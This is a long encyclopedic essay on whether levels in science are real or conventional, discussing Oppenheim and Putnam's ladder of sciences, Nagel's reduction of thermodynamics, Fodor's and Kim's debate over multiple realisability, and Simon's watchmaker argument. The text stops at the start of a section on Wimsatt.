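# Reductionism and levels in science: whether levels of description are real or convenient abstractions

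## What a level is and what it would mean for levels to be real

Reductionism is a family of claims about how the sciences of large or complicated things, such as organisms, minds and economies, depend on the sciences of their parts. People who argue about it nearly always speak of levels, from the molecular up through the cellular and psychological to the social. Philosophers of science disagree about whether these levels are divisions in nature, features of particular mechanisms or conveniences of description, and a few deny that there are any levels.

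*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) collects several explanations for the sinking of the Titanic. An observer at the time might have said that the ship hit an iceberg. A physicist would point to the force of the collision, which deformed the hull, and an engineer to poor rivets and steel. A historian could mention that the crew had no binoculars and saw the ice too late, and a psychologist that they felt pressure to finish the voyage quickly and went too fast. All these explanations can be true together. *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, 2024) treats such compatibility as the mark of explanations at different levels, since rival explanations at a single level tend to exclude one another. For example, a lightning strike or a discarded match may have started a bushfire, but very probably not both, and climate change could also explain the fire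 in either case.

The vocabularies in the Titanic case do not obviously correspond to layers in the world. Rivets are parts of a hull, so perhaps the engineer's answer sits below the physicist's. But the other explanations can't be ordered this way, because binoculars are not made of rivets and the crew's hurry is not made of binoculars. Robertson and Wilson note that it is tempting to move from levels in how we explain things to levels in reality.

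The idea that reality has levels took its modern form in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018). The philosophers Samuel Alexander and C. D. Broad belonged to the emergentists, who held that new kinds of property arise as matter becomes more complex. They distinguished a few broad "levels of existence": the physical, the chemical, the vital and the mental. The organicist biologists Joseph Woodger, Joseph Needham and Ludwig von Bertalanffy arrived at levels through a dispute within biology. Mechanists held that an organism was nothing more than its chemistry, while vitalists added non-physical forces. The organicists rejected both views and held that organisation distinguishes living matter. Woodger wrote in 1929 that an organism divides into organ systems, organs, tissues, cells and cell parts, and that the relations among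 these "can only be studied at their own levels". These levels are more numerous than the emergentists' and are nested, with each whole containing the parts below it. The word "level" soon spread beyond both groups, and by 1960 the philosopher Mario Bunge could list nine meanings for it.

### Six things that people call levels

Craver suggests in *Levels* (2015) that we can find out what someone means by "level" by asking what kinds of item are being ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level. The answers differ among the senses of "level" that matter most here.

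| Sense of "level" | What it sorts | What makes one higher | What puts two on the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or rate (a scale) | objects, processes | being larger or slower | falling in the same range |
| Part and whole | things and their parts | having the other as a part | no rule, except that neither is part of the other |
| Scientific discipline | fields of research | roughly, studying larger or more composite things | no precise rule |
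| Description | systems of concepts | ignoring distinctions that the other draws | drawing the same distinctions |
| Explanation | answers to "why" questions | depends on the theory of explanation | depends on the theory of explanation |
| Mechanism | the working of a mechanism and of its components | having the other as a working component | no general rule |

Some of these rankings agree often enough that they are easy to confuse. A part is never larger than its whole, so part-whole levels tend to line up with size. But a smaller thing need not be part of a larger one. A five-millimetre louse is far smaller than the thirteen-metre whale it clings to, but it isn't part of the whale. Eronen (2021) points out in *The levels problem in psychopathology* that things on the same part-whole level can also differ enormously in size, as do the mitochondria, proteins and free-floating sodium ions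 that are components of a cell. And a part-whole ranking comes in steps, while a scale is continuous, so there need not be a sharp boundary between the scale of molecules and the scale of neurons.

Even parts and wholes do not always nest. One neuron can belong to both a circuit and a separate ensemble, just as one drummer can play in a rock band and a jazz quartet. Mace and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that the brain has no single privileged bottom level of organisation.

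Disciplines fit the picture of layers worst. Astrophysicists study far larger things than economists do, but it would be odd to put astrophysics above economics for that reason. Cognitive neuroscientists study everything from ions to the behaviour of whole organisms. Two people who study the same objects may also divide them into different parts. Camillo Golgi, who stained cells with silver nitrate, would have listed a cell's visible shapes and organs as its parts, while Alan Hodgkin, who studied electrical signals in the squid's giant axon, would have listed membranes, conductances and voltage gradients. Craver infers that the boundaries between disciplines are an unreliable guide to what exists. This counts against schemes such as Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's six levels, each of which has its own science.

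Levels of description are easy to create. Robertson and Wilson observe that dropping a decimal place from a measurement gives a new one, though nobody learns anything from it. A level of explanation must also answer some question about the system. Mechanistic levels are more restricted, because a component has a level only relative to the mechanism in which it works.

The psychological level is hard to place on nearly every row of the table. Eronen finds that a state of rumination has a size only in a metaphorical sense. Sadness and rumination may be parts of a depression, but they are not material parts in the way that neurons are parts of a brain. Time distinguishes the psychological level better, since neurons and circuits change over milliseconds or seconds, and psychological states more often over minutes, hours or days. But time is a continuous scale too, so it doesn't determine where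 psychology begins. A symptom such as insomnia can also be classed as either psychological or biological.

### Temperature and the motions of molecules

Three technical concepts recur in arguments about levels, and a gas illustrates all of them. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) uses the example of two boxes of gas with the same pressure, temperature and volume. The boxes have the same description in thermodynamics but different descriptions in statistical mechanics, which treats heat in terms of molecular motion, because the molecules in each box presumably move differently.

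Coarse-graining is the step from the molecular description to the thermodynamic one: it groups many detailed states into one less detailed state. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes it as a map from the velocities of all N molecules to a single number:

(v₁, …, v_N) ↦ T, with T = m⟨v²⟩ / 3

Here m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds, and the units set Boltzmann's constant to one. If four molecules all move at speed 5, their average squared speed is 25. If two move at speed 1 and two at speed 7, the average is (1 + 1 + 49 + 49) / 4, which is also 25. The map sends both arrangements to the same T, so the individual speeds can't be recovered from T.

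Temperature is sharply defined only for large numbers of particles, and it makes no sense to assign one to a single particle. Rizi puts the relative size of temperature fluctuations at 1/√N, which is one half for four molecules and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³.

Because T is a function of the velocities, two gases of this kind cannot differ in temperature unless their molecules differ in motion. This relation is called supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference" and uses the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, so these supervene on the microphysical details of the canvas, but the price does not, because the copy need not sell for the same amount.

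Multiple realisability is the possibility that many different lower-level states realise one higher-level state, as the two sets of four molecules do. Philosophers usually prefer "realise" to "produce" because the lower-level state constitutes the higher-level one rather than causing it. The motion of the molecules in hot soup, for example, constitutes the soup's heat, and some philosophers would say that it is the heat. Craver retells the story of a cookbook that mistook this motion for a cause, explaining that in a microwave oven the excited molecules rub together and heat the soup by friction.

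In the gas, all the realisers are of one sort, molecules in motion. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates this modest kind of multiple realisability from a more substantive thesis, made famous by Putnam and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that quite different physical materials can realise the same mental state, such as pain in a human and in an octopus. Temperature is also multiply realisable in the substantive sense. The textbook formula "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" holds for gases but fails for most other systems, as te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz (2022) stress in *Is thermodynamics fundamental?*. Electromagnetic radiation has a temperature, and so does a system of spins (the magnetic moments of particles), but neither temperature is an average of kinetic energy. Te Vrugt and colleagues count this against the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics,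 in the sense of deriving one theory from the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, other philosophers conclude instead that reductions may proceed one domain at a time, since temperature is a standard example of successful reduction even though it is one thing in a gas, another in a solid and another in a plasma.

Coarse-graining can change what is true of a system. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) describes how the detailed states may follow deterministic laws while the coarse ones do not. This happens when two detailed states that the coarse description lumps together have different futures.

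Neither supervenience nor coarse-graining is enough to make a level real, because both are too easy to come by. The property of being a haircut or a halibut supervenes on the properties of being a haircut and being a halibut, but no science needs it. Similarly, any way of lumping states together defines a coarse-graining map. According to Rizi, temperature is different because the description still predicts after most of the detail has been discarded. It is harder to say whether nature also dictates how states are lumped together. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) considers a narrower case, the cells into which Ludwig Boltzmann's theory divides the possible states of a molecule. One defence of the cells appeals to an objective separation between micro and macro scales. Quantum mechanics does limit how narrowly a state can be confined in both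 position and momentum, but classical mechanics by itself sets no such limit. Nor would a separation of scales explain why it is legitimate to coarse-grain position and momentum but not energy. The *Field Guide* concludes that it is safest to treat this coarse-graining as a mere expedient. The same worry could arise for other levels of description, though temperature's record of prediction makes it easier to defend than most.

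### Three reductionist claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of reductionism. Ontological reduction is the claim that each organism (or mind, or society) consists only of physical things and their interactions. Theoretical reduction, which the entry calls epistemic, is the claim that higher-level theories follow from lower-level ones, or that lower-level facts explain what the higher-level theories describe. Methodological reduction is the advice to investigate a system at the lowest possible level, by studying its parts. None of the three straightforwardly entails another. Most philosophers and biologists accept ontological reduction in some form, and the current disputes are about theories and methods.

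Fodor showed in 1974 how to accept the ontological claim and reject the theoretical one. His argument rests on the difference between types and tokens. The string "1 1 2" contains three tokens but only two types of numeral. Fodor granted that every individual mental event is a physical event, but denied that each type of mental event matches a type that physics recognises. If creatures with very different nervous systems can all be in pain, the physical counterpart of "pain" is a long list of alternatives, such as one state in humans or another in octopuses. Such a list is unlikely to appear in any law of physics. Fodor argued that without a law identifying pain with a single physical type, nobody can derive psychology from physics in the way reductionists had hoped.

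The encyclopedia's entry on multiple realizability sets out some replies. Robert Richardson objected that derivation needs only one-way links, from each physical state to pain, and multiple realisability does not threaten those. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim accepted a separate reduction for each kind of creature. Neither reply shows that Fodor's combination of views is inconsistent, even if it is wrong about psychology.

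It is easier still to accept the ontological claim but reject the methodological advice. Eronen gives the example of Denis Noble, who developed the first mathematical model of the heartbeat. Noble first looked for a pacemaker among the ion channels in heart cell membranes, but there was none. The channels open and close according to the cell's electrical potential, their joint activity changes that potential, and this feedback loop produces the rhythm. The best models of the rhythm describe whole cells, although everything involved is physical. Eronen quotes Herbert Simon's remark that an in-principle reductionist "may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

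One can also accept the method without accepting the theory. Mace and colleagues argue that experiments on cells and molecules are indispensable to the study of memory but will not explain it on their own.

Accepting ontological reduction does not settle whether levels are real. Even if a cell is nothing but molecules, the cellular level could be a real division in nature or just a convenient way for biologists to talk.

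### Natural kinds and conventions

That further question resembles an older one about classification. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an intuitive example, though strong conventionalists hold that scientists construct even the chemical elements rather than discover them. What a chemist learns from one sample of zinc carries over to the next. The elements also have gaps between them. A chlorine atom has seventeen protons and an argon atom has eighteen, with no atom in between. "Culinary vegetable", by contrast, is a convention. It is not arbitrary, since cooks have good reasons for it, but those reasons have to do with cooking.

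Realism about levels is the view that levels exist independently of anyone's interests or ways of describing the world. If levels are real in the way chemical elements are, most things should fall clearly on one level or another. Knowing that something is at the cellular level should support conclusions about how it behaves. Researchers with different purposes should also arrive at the same divisions between levels.

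Conventionalism about levels is the view that we choose whether and where to draw them according to our purposes. It suggests that levels differ by smooth gradations, that their boundaries change with the question being asked, and that a thing's level reveals little about it beyond the criterion that put it there. *Is metaphor a natural kind?* gives an example of such a grouping, the class of objects that weigh more than 50 kg. Membership is definite but supports almost no inferences about the members. A level that is only a slice of the size scale would be just as uninformative, unless other properties happened to cluster in that slice. The flat view goes further and denies that the world has levels, on the ground that everything lies on one plane.

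These predictions are less decisive than they look. The expectation of gaps goes back at least to John Locke, who, on one reading, thought that genuine species would have chasms between them, saw only gradations, and concluded that the species people name are conventional. But his argument rests on what people have found, and nature may have divisions nobody has located. Successful inference does not settle the matter either. Some recent accounts define kinds by how well they serve human interests in making inferences, and in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) argues that this is compatible with conventionalism but not with traditional realism. A realist who points to what biologists can infer about cells must therefore also argue that the success comes from nature's own divisions.

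John Dupré, who calls his view "promiscuous realism," holds that there are countless ways of sorting the world into kinds, which cut across one another and suit different interests, and that many of them are real. A calla lily is a lily in common speech but not in botany, and neither classification is mistaken. If levels were like this, a physiologist's levels could cut across an ecologist's, and both sets could be real. But Dupré also denies that real kinds need sharp boundaries, so a realist about levels who followed him could no longer use gaps between levels, or agreement between researchers, as evidence that the levels are real. That makes it hard to say what observation would distinguish this position from conventionalism. Dupré answers that the members of a kind really do share properties, whichever interest led someone to group them.

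## The view that nature and the sciences form one ladder

The most ambitious form of realism about levels arranges everything in nature on a single ladder, with a science for each rung. Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), gave it six rungs: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Philosophers now usually call this the layer-cake model. Kim became one of its critics, but in a 2005 footnote he still described it as the only scheme of levels "worked out with some precision" (quoted in Earley, *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry*).

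Oppenheim and Putnam drew up the ladder to work out how the sciences could become one. In what they called unitary science, the laws of a single discipline would explain everything that the laws of the others explain. They thought this credible enough to serve as a working hypothesis, though they did not think anyone had shown it to be possible. They wanted to answer the charge that believing in it was "a mere act of faith".

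### How small reductions would add up

Oppenheim had already defined reduction in a paper with John Kemeny. On their definition, a theory T₁ reduces a theory T₂ if T₂ contains terms that T₁ lacks, T₁ explains any observation that T₂ explains, and T₁ is at least as well systematised as T₂. The last condition allows T₁ to be more complicated than T₂ if it explains enough more to compensate.

A microreduction is a reduction in which T₁ deals with the parts of the things that T₂ deals with. Cells are parts of animals, so a theory of cells would microreduce a theory of animals if it explained everything the theory of animals explains. Oppenheim and Putnam speak of a potential microreduction when one science studies the parts of the things another studies but nobody has yet found the reducing theory. Each step of their ladder requires only a potential microreduction, so they could draw the ladder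 first and then ask how many of the reductions scientists had completed.

Oppenheim and Putnam set six conditions on a system of levels. There must be several levels, but only finitely many. There must be a single lowest level, since otherwise completing every reduction could leave more than one basic science. Everything above the lowest level must break down into things on the next level down. Nothing may have a part on a level higher than its own. Finally, the levels must be natural by the standards of current science, so that each step down is a major step toward reduction to physics.

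A thing can belong to several levels at once. Anything that breaks down entirely into molecules counts as belonging to the molecular level, so that level includes people as well as water molecules. The highest level to which a thing belongs is its "proper" level. A man's proper level is that of living things, and a phone booth's is that of molecules. Oppenheim and Putnam use this scheme to explain how a physicist can talk about all physical objects and thereby talk about living things, though not as living things.

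The argument for unity depends on the transitivity of microreduction: if A microreduces B, and B microreduces C, then A microreduces C. Oppenheim and Putnam agreed that it would be "fantastic" to expect an explanation of even the simplest psychological regularity directly from subatomic physics. But neuroscientists might explain psychological laws by the behaviour of neurons, biochemists might explain neurons by their molecules, and physicists might explain the molecules by their atoms. Psychology would then be reduced to atomic physics in principle, although deriving one person's behaviour from their particles would remain hopelessly impractical.

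This claim only means something if there are limits on what a lower-level theory may contain. Suppose someone invents the property Tran, which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then explains the transparency of water by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To rule this out, Oppenheim and Putnam attach to each level a list of the theoretical terms that scientists currently use for it. Whether a reduction exists is then an empirical matter. But the lists can grow. They point out that John Dalton's theory of molecules might not reduce to a theory of atoms that ignores their electrical properties, but might reduce once physicists add those properties. A failed reduction therefore refutes only the current version of the hypothesis. They say that stronger evidence against unity would be a need for attributes that matter for living things and have no connection with anything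 in inanimate nature.

### The evidence in 1958

The best evidence came from the bottom of the ladder. Physicists and chemists had explained valence, chemical bonds, the elasticity of rubber and the hardness of diamond by the behaviour of atoms and electrons. For cells, Oppenheim and Putnam relied on James Watson and Francis Crick's five-year-old model of DNA. The bases on its two strands pair up, so when the strands separate, each can act as a template for a new partner. This explains how a cell copies its genetic information.

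The examples at the level of whole animals were more speculative. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had designed networks of idealised neurons that could solve any problem reducible to a fixed sequence of logical steps. These networks used about ten thousand elements, far fewer than the ten billion neurons then estimated for the brain, but made no allowance for delays or random errors. John von Neumann allowed for both, using bundles of nerves that could repeat an operation as many as 20,000 times as a check. Oppenheim and Putnam called the resulting explanations of memory and pattern recognition hypothetical, and left it to physiologists to find out whether brains contain such networks.

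As evidence about social groups, Oppenheim and Putnam cited tentative work on hormones and insect castes, and experiments in which male hormone affected the pecking order of hens. They also cited economics, arguing that economists derive group phenomena from the preferences and choices of individuals. One example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. They found no accepted theory in sociology, only attempted microreductions.

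Oppenheim and Putnam added indirect evidence to this record. Things on lower levels generally existed before those on higher levels, and sometimes the higher ones visibly form out of the lower, as when separate slime-mould amoebae clump together into a crawling slug. Researchers at the University of California had also produced active tobacco mosaic virus by mixing noninfectious viral protein with nucleic acid. Oppenheim and Putnam regarded such synthesis as the strongest evidence for a microreduction short of finding the reducing theory.

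The virus experiment is good evidence that making a virus requires nothing besides the molecules and their arrangement, which supports ontological reduction. It is weaker evidence that a theory of molecules could replace a theory of infection, as unitary science requires. The historical record is also mixed. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, observed that new specialised disciplines had appeared at least as often as old ones had been reduced to physics, so past successes alone could hardly account for the enthusiasm for reduction.

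### Nagel's model

Most later arguments assume Ernest Nagel's definition of reduction. *The Structure of Science* (1961) defines it as the explanation of one theory, or set of experimental laws, by another theory, usually one from a different domain. Some reductions are straightforward because both theories use the same concepts, as in the reduction of Galileo's laws of falling bodies to Isaac Newton's mechanics. Reductions are difficult when the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks.

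The simplest way around this is to identify the things a rule mentions with things that a lower-level science describes. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, uses the example of the cooking rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. To derive this rule from chemistry, one identifies baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂. Philosophers call these connecting statements bridge principles, or bridge laws.

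Nagel's main example is the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, and he illustrates it with the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. A simple version of the derivation starts with N molecules of mass m in a cubic box of side L. A molecule that hits a wall with speed vₓ bounces back with the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It hits that wall again after a time 2L/vₓ, and its average force on the wall is therefore mvₓ²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure:

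P = N m⟨vₓ²⟩ / V

Nobody can track the individual molecules, so the derivation also needs a statistical assumption. If no direction of motion is favoured, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, and

PV = N m⟨v²⟩ / 3

This equation is still not the Boyle-Charles law, because it has no temperature term. Substituting the bridge principle T = m⟨v²⟩ / 3, in the units used earlier for a gas, gives PV = NT.

It is not obvious what sort of statement the bridge principle is. Nagel points out that people who say their milk is at 10°C are surely not asserting anything about molecular energies, and most of them would not know how. A common answer is that bridge principles report discovered identities rather than definitions. Kenneth Schaffner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, remarked that nobody found out that genes are DNA by analysing the meaning of the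 words. Paul Feyerabend, however, doubted that the statistical theory has a term with the same meaning as "temperature" in classical thermodynamics, which defines it through idealised heat engines.

Actual reductions also tend to change the theory they reduce. Te Vrugt and colleagues report an argument that thermodynamics is only approximately correct, since its account of phase transitions, such as boiling, is true only of infinite systems. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler (2025) follows Schaffner in holding that scientists usually derive a corrected theory that resembles the original. He thinks these corrections are the main motive for attempting reductions.

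The average of the squared speeds over time is a real property of the gas only if the gas is in equilibrium, and Kistler argues that nobody can derive that equilibrium from the molecular description alone. The derivation also uses an ensemble, an imagined collection of copies of the system, which corresponds to nothing in a description of the molecules. He still counts this as a reduction, but it draws on concepts from outside the lower level, and physicists could construct it only because they had already found the laws of thermodynamics by studying large systems.

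### Fodor's argument from money

Fodor's subtitle, *The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, was a reply to Oppenheim and Putnam. He granted that every event is physical, so he disputed only the claim that the laws of the special sciences (those other than basic physics) reduce to physical laws.

Suppose a special science has a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. On the version of Nagel's model that Fodor attacks, reducing this law requires a physical law that P₁ events bring about P₂ events, and bridge laws that match S₁ with P₁ and S₂ with P₂. Fodor defines the kinds of a science as, roughly, the categories that appear in its laws. For example, many events are movements of something to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but that category appears in no law, so it is not a kind. Reduction in this sense therefore requires every kind in economics or psychology to match a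 kind in physics.

Fodor tests this on Gresham's law. People make monetary exchanges with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed checks. A physical description that covered all of them would be a long disjunction (P₁ or P₂ or P₃ ...). A bridge law would also have to cover every form of money that people could have used but never did, so the list has no natural end. Fodor thought that a match between monetary exchange and a single physical kind would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He expected the same problem in psychology, especially if automata without neurons can have psychological states.

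A reductionist can ask why the long disjunction should not count as a kind. If each physical form of S₁ leads by law to some physical form of S₂, a law connecting the two disjunctions seems to follow. Fodor denies that it does. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but he does not think it is also a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. He admits that one may disagree, but only by giving up the idea that kinds are whatever laws mention.

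He also argues that his picture better explains why psychological laws have exceptions when the laws of basic physics presumably do not. If strict bridge laws connected the two, psychological laws could not have exceptions either. But if S₁ has many physical forms, one of them may fail to produce any form of S₂. The psychological law then fails in that case, even though every physical law holds.

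Oppenheim and Putnam counted Gresham's law as a successful reduction, while Fodor used it to argue against reductionism. Oppenheim and Putnam explained the law by the choices of individuals, one level down, where it does not matter whether the money is paper or shell. Fodor asked for the law's counterpart in physics. He could accept their step from economics to psychology and still reject the step from psychology to neurology. Transitivity would then not extend the reduction to physics, because it requires every step in between.

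It is less clear that Fodor refutes Oppenheim and Putnam's own definition of reduction, which never required bridge laws. They said explicitly that a lower science could replace a higher one even if nobody could define the higher one's terms. Fodor could still appeal to their requirement that the reducing theory be as systematic as the one it replaces. A physics that dealt separately with wampum, bills and checks might explain every transaction but be much less systematic than a single generalisation about money.

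Fodor was a realist about the kinds that higher-level sciences study. He argued that if different neural structures perform the same psychological function, the kinds psychologists need are not among the kinds of neurology, however well anyone can see the neurons. He was replying to some reductionists' view that psychology exists only because brains are hidden and neurons are small.

### Kim's reply and local reductions

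Kim accepted multiple realisability and argued that it causes more trouble for psychology than for reduction. His analogy in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If people had examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but records later showed that every piece was jadeite, they would have no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore combines two laws, one for each mineral, and evidence for one does not support the other.

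If researchers establish that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans, Kim sees no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work by an entirely different mechanism. He asks why pain itself should be a kind if the physical states that realise it are too varied to form one. On this view, there would be separate sciences of human and Martian pain, but no general science of pain.

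Fodor's 1974 paper contains the start of an answer. Things with very different physical structures share countless properties, and some of those properties might obey laws. Temperature seems to be an example, since physicists generalise about it across gases and radiation. But one can still ask why different materials so often conform to one law. The title of Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*, comes from a question Fodor raised while defending his view against Kim.

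Kim's "local" reductions, one for each kind of creature, rest on bridge laws restricted to that kind. For example, if x is human, then x is in pain if and only if x is in neural state N. With enough such laws, scientists could derive human psychology from human neurobiology, and reptile psychology from reptile neurobiology. Kim suspects that even the standard examples of reduction in other sciences are local.

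One objection is that brains differ from person to person and change with age or injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists would not search for the neural basis of mental states across a whole species unless they had reason to expect enough similarity. And even if each brain needed its own bridge laws, psychology would still be reducible brain by brain, although the research might no longer be worth doing. This reply preserves the reductionist's metaphysical claim but makes it less scientifically interesting, because a reduction that covers one brain explains very little about people in general.

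Ned Block objected that local reductions leave out what all pains have in common. Kim holds that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that functionalists, who define mental states by such patterns, can offer nothing more. On his view, either pain in general is a disjunctive physical property, or "pain" is a useful concept that picks out no single property. He accepts that the second option is eliminativism in a sense, although individual pains would still exist.

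Kim and Fodor disagree less than their labels suggest. Fodor thought that the real purpose of reduction was to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to special-science laws, and Kim remarks that this is the same as local reduction. They still disagree about whether the general category is a real kind. Even Kim's answer gives up part of Oppenheim and Putnam's project, because psychology has to be reduced separately for each sort of creature.

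### Whether there is one ladder

Fodor's argument was about theories and left the layers of things in place. He and other philosophers hold that everything is physical but reject the unity of science. Baxendale argues in *The Layer Cake Model of the World and Non-Reductive Physicalism* that they still rely on those layers. In 2002, Kim questioned the layers themselves.

A whole is not always at a higher level than its parts. A slab of marble, for example, has smaller pieces of marble as parts but is not at a higher level than they are. Oppenheim and Putnam can account for this, because their rules assign the slab and its pieces the same proper level, the molecular one. But those rules also put a mountain at the same level as a single water molecule, which is not what most people mean by a level.

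Kim also objected that the ordering branches like a tree. Molecules are parts of cells, which are parts of animals, but molecules are also parts of rocks, which are parts of mountains, with no cells on that branch. Above molecules, Oppenheim and Putnam's ladder follows only the living branch. Part-whole relations alone do not determine whether a mountain is at the level of a cell, an animal, or neither.

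The levels have gaps even among living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of blood, whose direct constituents include water and vitamins as well as cells. An animal with blood therefore does not break down entirely into cells, although the fourth of the six conditions seems to require that it does.

Miller (2024), in *Looking for Levels*, thinks realists can accept such gaps. A computer folder can contain both files and further folders, and some branches of a file system go deeper than others, yet each file has a definite place. Similarly, geologists can identify rock layers even where erosion has brought together layers that normally lie far apart. These comparisons show that levels can be objective even if they are irregular. They answer the objection about branching less well, because geologists can match layers across a fault by fossils or magnetic polarity,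 and nobody has offered a comparable marker for cells and mountains.

Kim's example of an android raises the question of what such a marker would be. If the android has a mind, it belongs with people for some purposes, but a complete description of it would need no biology. Miller replies that the android's physical properties can stay on the physical level whether or not it also has mental ones. This reply assigns levels to properties rather than to whole objects, which is a considerable change from a ladder whose rungs are cells and animals.

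The mismatch between levels and disciplines is less of a problem for the ladder view than critics often assume. Oppenheim and Putnam conceded that the six sciences on their ladder were largely fictitious, since no actual science studies only molecules and things made of them. They proposed describing each real science by six coordinates, one for how much information it contains about each level. A field that studies everything from ions to behaviour would then lie between the axes. They expected these positions to change as microreduction continued, with biology moving closer to particle physics.

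According to Miller, Kim's most serious objection is that levels make sense only for emergentists. If chemists could explain everything that biologists explain, and physicists everything that chemists explain, then physicists could explain it all, and the levels in between would not be needed for explanation. Levels would exist only where reduction had failed or was unfinished. Oppenheim and Putnam might not have minded, since they introduced their levels to mark the steps still separating current science from unitary science. But the result is awkward for anyone who wants levels to be permanent features of nature.

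Kistler defends levels in nature but thinks that only some form of emergence can justify them. He holds that a new level exists where interacting parts form wholes with qualitatively different properties, as when atoms that are neither hard nor transparent form a solid that is both. He also takes the existence of a successful science as evidence for a level of its own. He recognises that this evidence is hard to use, because disciplines come and go and it is debatable whether botany or meteorology marks out a separate level.

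Even if nature and the sciences don't form a single ladder, animals still have cells as parts, the DNA model still explains how cells copy their genes, and explanations can still be chained together wherever each link holds. Baxendale (2018), in *Levels of Organisation in Scientific Practice*, keeps levels as tools that researchers choose, according to their purpose, to represent a particular system. Lynne Rudder Baker, whose view Miller discusses, was more realist about levels. She held that a whole with emergent properties is on a higher level than its parts, but that there is no general fact about whether two unrelated wholes are on the same level.

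Even this local ordering requires a way to tell which properties create a level, and the characteristic properties of life do not always occur together. Miller points out that red blood cells keep their internal conditions stable but have no genetic material, while mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own genes but a less robust membrane.

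## The view that levels are clusters of stable regularities

If nature has levels but they don't form a single ranking of objects, something else must separate one level from the next. Herbert Simon and the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt distinguished levels by how things interact. On their view, a level is a region, usually a range of sizes, where things interact mostly with one another and stable regularities are unusually common. This is a form of realism, since the strength of an interaction doesn't depend on how anyone describes it, but it allows levels to be blurred and, in some places, missing.

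### Simon's watchmakers

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are stronger and faster than those between them. His example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) was a building whose rooms have walls that insulate fairly well, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. Someone predicting the next few days can therefore use one average temperature per room and ignore the cubicles.

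He argued that complex systems that last are likely to be built this way, and illustrated this with two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts and have a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a part. An interruption makes the unfinished assembly fall to pieces. Tempus puts all 1,000 parts together in one go. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 assemblies.

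Tempus finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora finishes a small assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Simon estimated that an interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, and multiplied three ratios:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

So Tempus should take about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is roughly twice the true figure, because Simon charged Hora five parts for every attempt, when nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. With a chance q of adding a part safely, the expected number of steps needed to complete an assembly of n parts is

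(q⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − q)

This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. It gives 10.57 steps per assembly for Hora, or about 1,170 for the whole watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

Simon's conclusion still holds after the correction, but it depends on the interruption rate. If interruptions came once in 10,000 parts, Tempus would need about 1,050 steps and Hora about 1,110, so building in modules would be slightly slower. The argument gives a reason to expect modules only where disturbances are frequent enough to ruin large unfinished structures.

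Povich and Craver argue in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that Simon's point was about stability, not assembly, so it isn't undermined by the objection that watches don't reproduce and evolution doesn't put organisms together piece by piece. An organism can regulate, lose or repair a nearly independent part without upsetting the others. They also cite work finding that modular networks keep their connections short under random attack better than less modular ones do. They accept that some systems, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no modules between the whole and its smallest parts.

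This makes it likely that many long-lived systems have layers of organisation. It gives much less reason to think that the layers of one system match those of another, which a general "cellular level" or "molecular level" would require.

### Wimsatt's peaks

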